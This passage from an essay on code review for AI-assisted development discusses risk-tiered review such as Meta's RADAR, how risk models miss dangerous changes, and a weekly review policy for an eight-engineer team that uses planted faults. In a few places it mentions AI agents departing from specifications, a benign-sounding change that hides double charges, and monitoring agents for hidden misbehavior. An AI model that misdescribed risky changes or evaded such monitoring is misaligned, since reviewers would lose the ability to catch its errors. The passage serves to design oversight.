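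Smaller changes are easier to understand, and 47% of developers said that at least half the time they ran into a change that was too large. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and it can hide a fault that depends on two parts. For example, one change might add the shop's retry and another might send a parcel for every payment confirmation, and each could look fine to a reviewer who never saw the other.

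Reviewing a plan before any code exists can save more time. An engineering manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues asks his team to write down the design and the reasons for it, and to keep this document with the change. A senior engineer could read a one-page plan for the retry in ten minutes and ask about lost replies before the agent wrote any code.

Zietsman accidentally found evidence that written rules help reviewers. In the first attempt at one of his experiments, the description of each function stated the business rule that its code broke, so the AI reviewer only had to compare the two. He removed the rules to test what the model could catch without them. An expert who writes a rule down once can therefore help with many later reviews by people or machines. Zietsman also cites an industrial trial in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it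 worked from specifications written by people, though that doesn't show that it caught more defects. Specifications can also be incomplete, and an agent can depart from them.

### Saving senior engineers for the risky changes

Under a risk-tiered rule, changes that could do more damage get more review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a large working example called RADAR. It first excludes changes that need human judgment, such as those to code covered by financial-reporting law. A model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, an AI reviewer looks for problems, and automatic checks run. A change that passes every stage can be merged without human review.

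Meta's risk limit depends on the source of a change. By default, a change written by a person must be among the 5% with the lowest risk scores, while some trusted types of automated change need only be in the safer half. Each set of instructions for Meta's own coding agent needs a clean record over 60 days and has a daily limit. Meta permanently bars some sets that have caused incidents.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, so the comparison doesn't show that RADAR checks code better than people do.

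The risk model can also miss dangerous changes. Adams and colleagues give an example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes are dangerous. The model would flag 100 changes, including six of the dangerous ones. A flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one, but the other four dangerous changes would be among the 900 that get only a light review.

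In the online shop, an agent might change one number in a settings file so that every program tries again after an error. The change is tiny, outside the payment code, and described as improving reliability. A rule based on size and location would class it as routine, although some customers would now pay twice. An AI model that sorts changes could make the same mistake, since Liu and Gao found that AI models tend to accept false assurances that code is safe. A sensible rule would let a change's description raise its risk level but never lower it. Jarmak also recommends that people review a sample of unflagged changes to estimate how many risky ones the system misses.

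A simpler rule is to have a senior engineer approve every change, or at least every AI-assisted one. Amazon reportedly planned the narrower rule but denied requiring it. Such a rule makes it clear who is responsible, and Agarwal and colleagues quote some practitioners who say that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. But it also gives more work to the few people who are already busiest. Jarmak warns that naming an owner who has no power to stop or change the work "assigns accountability without control." A senior engineer with only a few minutes for each change has similarly little control.

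Research on monitoring AI agents for hidden misbehavior provides some evidence against blanket review. In an experiment that Jarmak cites, sending only selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over sending them every case, at the same rate of false alarms. Code review may be different, but reviewers' time is limited there too.

### A policy for a team of eight

A hypothetical team of eight engineers, two of them senior, receives 60 changes a week. It classes 12 as risky because they affect payments, logins, customer data or shared settings. Another 24 are ordinary and 24 are routine. A careful review takes an hour for a risky change and half an hour for any other.

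Approving everything would take the senior engineers 36 hours a week, or 18 each. If each could spare only nine, they would have to do every review in half the time it needs.

Under a combined policy, the senior engineers review only the risky changes and a random quarter of the routine ones. The other six engineers review the ordinary changes. One of the six also reads each risky change independently, then compares notes with the senior engineer, which helps train future reviewers. Tests and an AI reviewer check every change, and the team merges 18 routine changes a week without human review. Each week, the team also plants one fault in a risky change and one in an ordinary change.

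| Weekly work | Hours for the two senior engineers | Hours for the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Read four plans for risky work | 2 | 0 |
| Review 12 risky changes | 12 | 12 |
| Review 24 ordinary changes | 0 | 12 |
| Review six of the 24 routine changes | 3 | 0 |
| Review two changes with planted faults | 1 | 1.5 |
| Write code without AI, including risky parts | 6 | 12 |
| Diagnose an old fault | 2 | 6 |
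| Prepare planted faults and exercises | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 43.5 |

Each senior engineer spends 14 hours a week on this, including nine hours of reviewing and some time for practice. That is four hours less than approving everything. But if the number of risky changes doubled to 24, each senior engineer would need another six hours, and a busy manager would probably cut the practice first.

The best sign that the policy was failing would be a fall in the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. Approval rates and review times could still look healthy while that share fell. Planting two faults a week gives 26 results each quarter. A fall from 18 caught to 15 could easily be chance, but a fall to 10 would be a strong warning.

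The team could then find out what had gone wrong by giving the same reviewers a new set of changes, telling them that each contains a fault, and letting them take as long as they like. If the reviewers now find the faults, they still have the skill and were short of attention or time. The hours they had been spending on each review should help show which. If they still miss the faults, the cause is probably lost skill, or comprehension debt if they miss them only in systems that agents mostly wrote.

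Planted faults test the reviewers but not the rule that sorts the changes. The team can test the rule with its random sample of routine changes, where even one serious fault means that the rule classed a dangerous change as routine. But each dangerous change in the routine group has only a one-in-four chance of being sampled, so if there were five in three months, the team would miss all of them about 24% of the time.
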